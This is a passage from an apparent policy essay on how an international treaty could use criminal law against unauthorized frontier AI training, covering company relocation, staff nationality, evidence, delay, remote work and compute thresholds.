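The company could reincorporate in the host country before it trains anything. If its executives stayed where they were, as many do when companies move their legal home for tax reasons, the headquarters test would still cover it. If the executives moved as well, those who kept their citizenship would remain personally liable. The clause would not cover a company that foreigners founded and ran entirely outside the treaty. Parties would have to stop that company by denying it chips, which the MIRI draft would do by presuming against any sale to countries outside the treaty. Chip smuggling might also be the easiest crime to prove, as export offences were in the West German and Belgian chemical cases.

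Employees could change their nationality instead. Naturalization usually takes years, and someone who only acquires a second passport is still a citizen of the first country. But a government could grant citizenship by decree to the staff it wanted to hire. Scher and colleagues think the group critical to frontier AI development probably numbers in the hundreds, few enough for one country to naturalize. The treaty could extend the duty to anyone who had given up a party's citizenship within, say, the previous five years. That would be harder to justify under international law, because the person would be a foreigner at the time of the act. It might also be unnecessary in most cases, since people who give up their citizenship lose the automatic right to return home, and few engineers are likely to accept that for a job.

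A host government that wants the model can refuse to hand over evidence or suspects, and better drafting cannot prevent that. The home country may still be able to prosecute the parent company with records from head office, and remote staff leave login and salary records in countries that have joined the treaty. Whistleblowers could supply more evidence. The MIRI draft offers them asylum and forbids parties to retaliate with criminal charges, but an engineer who reports a training run may also have helped carry it out. The treaty would have to specify whether the protection covers the engineer's own part in the crime. Promising immunity would probably be justified if it stopped the run.

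Delay is a greater problem than evidence. The training run in the example lasts two months, while a criminal case can take years, and by then the company could have copied the finished model to many places. The threat of prison would have to deter the company before the run began. The home country should also be able to order the parent to cut off money, code and staff access within days, on weaker evidence than a conviction requires. Large sites would be easier to catch in time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about one with a thousand, the size in this example.

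A treaty can cover remote work by specifying that when an engineer in one country controls chips in another, the act takes place in both. Without such a rule, each government might wait for the other to act. Criminal law has long allowed for crimes that cross borders. Remote staff are easier to prosecute than colleagues who have moved abroad, because police can arrest them and seize their computers at home, and prosecutors can rely on territorial jurisdiction instead of nationality. A company that understood this would require its staff to move to the host country, and some would refuse.

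The strongest objection is that criminal law needs a clear line, but the danger comes from capabilities, which don't have one. For example, the definition in Sobel's British bill, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers systems that could seriously damage national security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the people in charge. A developer may not know whether a model meets that test until after training it, and expert witnesses could disagree even then.

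With a computing limit, companies would know in advance what is illegal, but the limit does not measure danger exactly. It would criminalize training a large but harmless model without permission, and would miss a small model that a better method had made dangerous. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, a company could in three years match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the limit. Criminal law often accepts such imprecision. Speed limits apply to careful drivers too, and many drug laws set penalties by weight. A computing limit is fair as long as people can find out what it is and apply for an exemption, and the MIRI draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But the parties would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and each reduction would expose more companies and researchers to prosecution.

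A limit on training also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. *The Closing Window* notes that if someone had already created a catastrophically dangerous system, governments would have to monitor how people ran it as well. The offence would then have to include using such a model abroad for forbidden purposes, such as designing biological weapons or building a more powerful AI. Prosecutors would again face the difficulty of proving purpose, which a limit on computing power was meant to avoid.
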